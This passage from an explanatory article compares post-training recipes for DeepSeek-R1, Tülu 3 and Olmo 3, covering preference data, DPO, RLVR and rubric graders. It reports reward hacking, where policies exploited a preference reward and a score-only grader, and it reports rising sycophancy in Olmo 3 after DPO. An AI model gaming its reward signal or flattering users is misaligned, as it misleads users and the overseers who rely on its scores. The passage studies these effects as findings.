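| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After stage 4 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Preference data was first used in stage 4 and came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled. The team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made sure preferred and rejected answers were of similar length overall. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final answer, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. A separate safety model evaluated the reasoning as well.

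Stage 4 lasted 1,700 steps, and the preference reward applied only in the last 400. When it applied for more steps, the policy began to exploit it. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

The jump in AlpacaEval during stage 4 suggests that the preference reward improved chat considerably, but the stage also added new prompts and more reasoning training, so the table doesn't isolate the reward's effect. AlpacaEval's judge is a language model, as is Arena-Hard's. The Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3, but DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the training pairs using that test's prompt format, which probably raised the score. A week after its release in January 2025, the finished model shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers.

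The language reward in stage 2 also expresses a human preference, written as a rule. Although it made the model slightly worse at coding, the team kept it because people find reasoning in one language easier to read.

### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, has a simpler order: SFT, then DPO on preference pairs, then RLVR. The scores of its largest version show what each stage contributed:

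| Tülu 3, 405 billion parameters | SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers (AlpacaEval 2) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Average of all tests, including safety | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO accounted for most of the gain in chat and cost some ability in maths, which RLVR more than restored.

The institute's later model, Olmo 3, keeps the three stages but changes the purpose of the middle one. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before answering, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 preference pairs without asking anyone to compare answers. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer in each pair, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. The researchers assumed that the larger model is usually better, and they wanted the difference between the two to teach better reasoning.

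SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered the model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, probably because the model had already learned from better examples. DPO on the same answers, paired with the rejected ones, raised the average to 72.9. A pair can therefore improve a model even when neither answer is worth imitating.

The team also tested whether the preference stage was still worth having once RLVR was available. These are average scores for the 7-billion-parameter model:

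| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 |

Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, and the gaps are small. But the team also found that the DPO model solved more AIME problems than the SFT model when allowed up to 32 attempts at each. That would make the DPO model a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which can only reward correct answers that the model produces.

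Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary conversation, uses about 260,000 pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 came from the large-against-small method, 125,000 came from a GPT judge, and 10,000 were conversations of several turns. Ettinger and colleagues had upgraded both the judge and the models that wrote the answers, but at first the judged pairs gave no better results than their old data, apparently because all the answers were now good. Adding answers from weak models and always rejecting the worst one raised the average score from 55.4 to 57.4.

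Human judgment still influenced training, but at a different stage. Preferred answers tended to be longer, so the team limited the difference in length between chat answers to 100 tokens. This lowered some benchmark scores, but the researchers almost always preferred the more concise model in informal trials, so they chose it. After reinforcement learning, the concise model also scored higher on the benchmarks than the wordier one.

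The last stage combined automatic checks with scores from 0 to 1 that a language model gave to chat answers. In the 7-billion-parameter Think model, this prevented the loss of chat quality that came from training on format instructions alone. It was less successful in the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, whose score on the 2025 AIME rose from 23.3 to 57.9 while its AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8.

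Sycophancy persisted even when human labellers were removed from the preference stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave in to a user's view. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Training on only the large-against-small pairs produced a higher rate than training on only the judged pairs. Nobody had picked the larger model's answers for being agreeable, so human labellers' liking for flattery can't be the direct cause. The larger model may have agreed with users more often than the smaller one.

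The order of the stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of Apertus 1.5, another open model, as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage.

### Written judgements and rubrics

Short stories and research plans have no answer key, but they can be scored by a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment before giving a score. Guo and colleagues used one in stage 3 for reasoning problems that simple rules could not mark. The model, DeepSeek-V3, received the question, a reference answer and the new answer, wrote an analysis, and then marked the new answer correct or incorrect.

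Ye and Benton tested how much the expert's written assessments matter, using a strong model as the expert. They trained one grader of short stories to reproduce the expert's full written assessments and another to reproduce only the scores. When they trained a policy against each, the policy exploited the score-only grader sooner, and that grader's agreement with the expert dropped quickly. The written assessments include what was wrong with a story, which a grader would otherwise have to infer from the score.

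Another option is a rubric, which breaks a judgement into criteria. In its simplest form, each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Suppose a rubric for an experiment plan gives 3 points for a testable hypothesis, 3 for a control group and 1 for a cost estimate. A plan that lacks only the control group scores 4 out of 7, or 0.57. OpenAI built its rule-based rewards for safety in much the same way.

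Ye and Benton's rubrics were looser, telling the grader what to consider and how to weigh it. A strong model wrote each one after reading ten stories with the expert's assessments and the weaker grader's. The researchers generated 20 rubrics at a time, kept the three that brought the grader closest to the expert, and averaged their scores. They did the same for plans of AI safety experiments, with ten rubrics at a time:

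| Share of the possible improvement achieved | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader with the expert's basic instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Weak grader with rubrics | up to 35% | about 35% |

Rubrics helped a lot with stories, where training with them took about a fiftieth of the expert judgements needed to train directly on the expert's scores. They did not help with plans. Rewriting the rubrics after the first round added little for either task. Ye and Benton suspect that once a policy has been trained against a grader, new instructions are no longer enough to correct the grader's judgement. Retraining the grader on the expert's critiques worked much better.

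### Who does the comparing now

In the recipes whose details are public, the source of preference data has changed a great deal:

| Model | Preference data | Who or what chose |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | People |
| Llama 2 (2023) | More than 1.4 million comparisons | People |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 66,000 pairs for helpfulness | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | 200,000 pairs | The larger model's answer always won |
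| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | 260,000 pairs | A GPT judge for about half, mostly model size for the rest |

Much of the remaining human work in these recipes produces material that software or a model can then use. DeepSeek's annotators rewrote and checked examples. Olmo 3's chat training includes university-level exam questions with answers by subject experts, and a model judge grades responses against those answers. The judge can use one expert answer to grade any number of attempts, while a human comparison covers only two.

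It is unknown how far this applies to the most capable models. Lambert writes that developers have not released full training details for the most complex models, and that by 2026 models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what share of the labels comes from people, or how many of those people are experts. The 2026 recipes Lambert describes, such as those for GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, are public mainly as sequences of stages, and a stage called reinforcement learning may use checks, model judges or human comparisons. Even DeepSeek's fairly open account, which reports that 106,000 answers were marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines, does not make clear who or what marked them.

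The open recipes suggest that preference optimisation has become one stage of training among several, while human comparisons are falling out of use. Both DeepSeek and the Allen Institute kept preference optimisation after adopting checkable rewards, and Olmo 3 did better with it than without. But DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness pairs and Olmo 3's preference data involved no human choices, except perhaps indirectly, because the models that did the judging had probably learned from human preferences themselves.

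The closed companies may not have gone as far. They have more money for labelling and hundreds of millions of users whose reactions they can record, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update. The case for asking people is also strongest for tasks that are hard to check. Guo and colleagues could not build a reliable reward for tasks like writing, and they call scaling up reinforcement learning for such tasks an open problem. They relied instead on examples that people had annotated and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.
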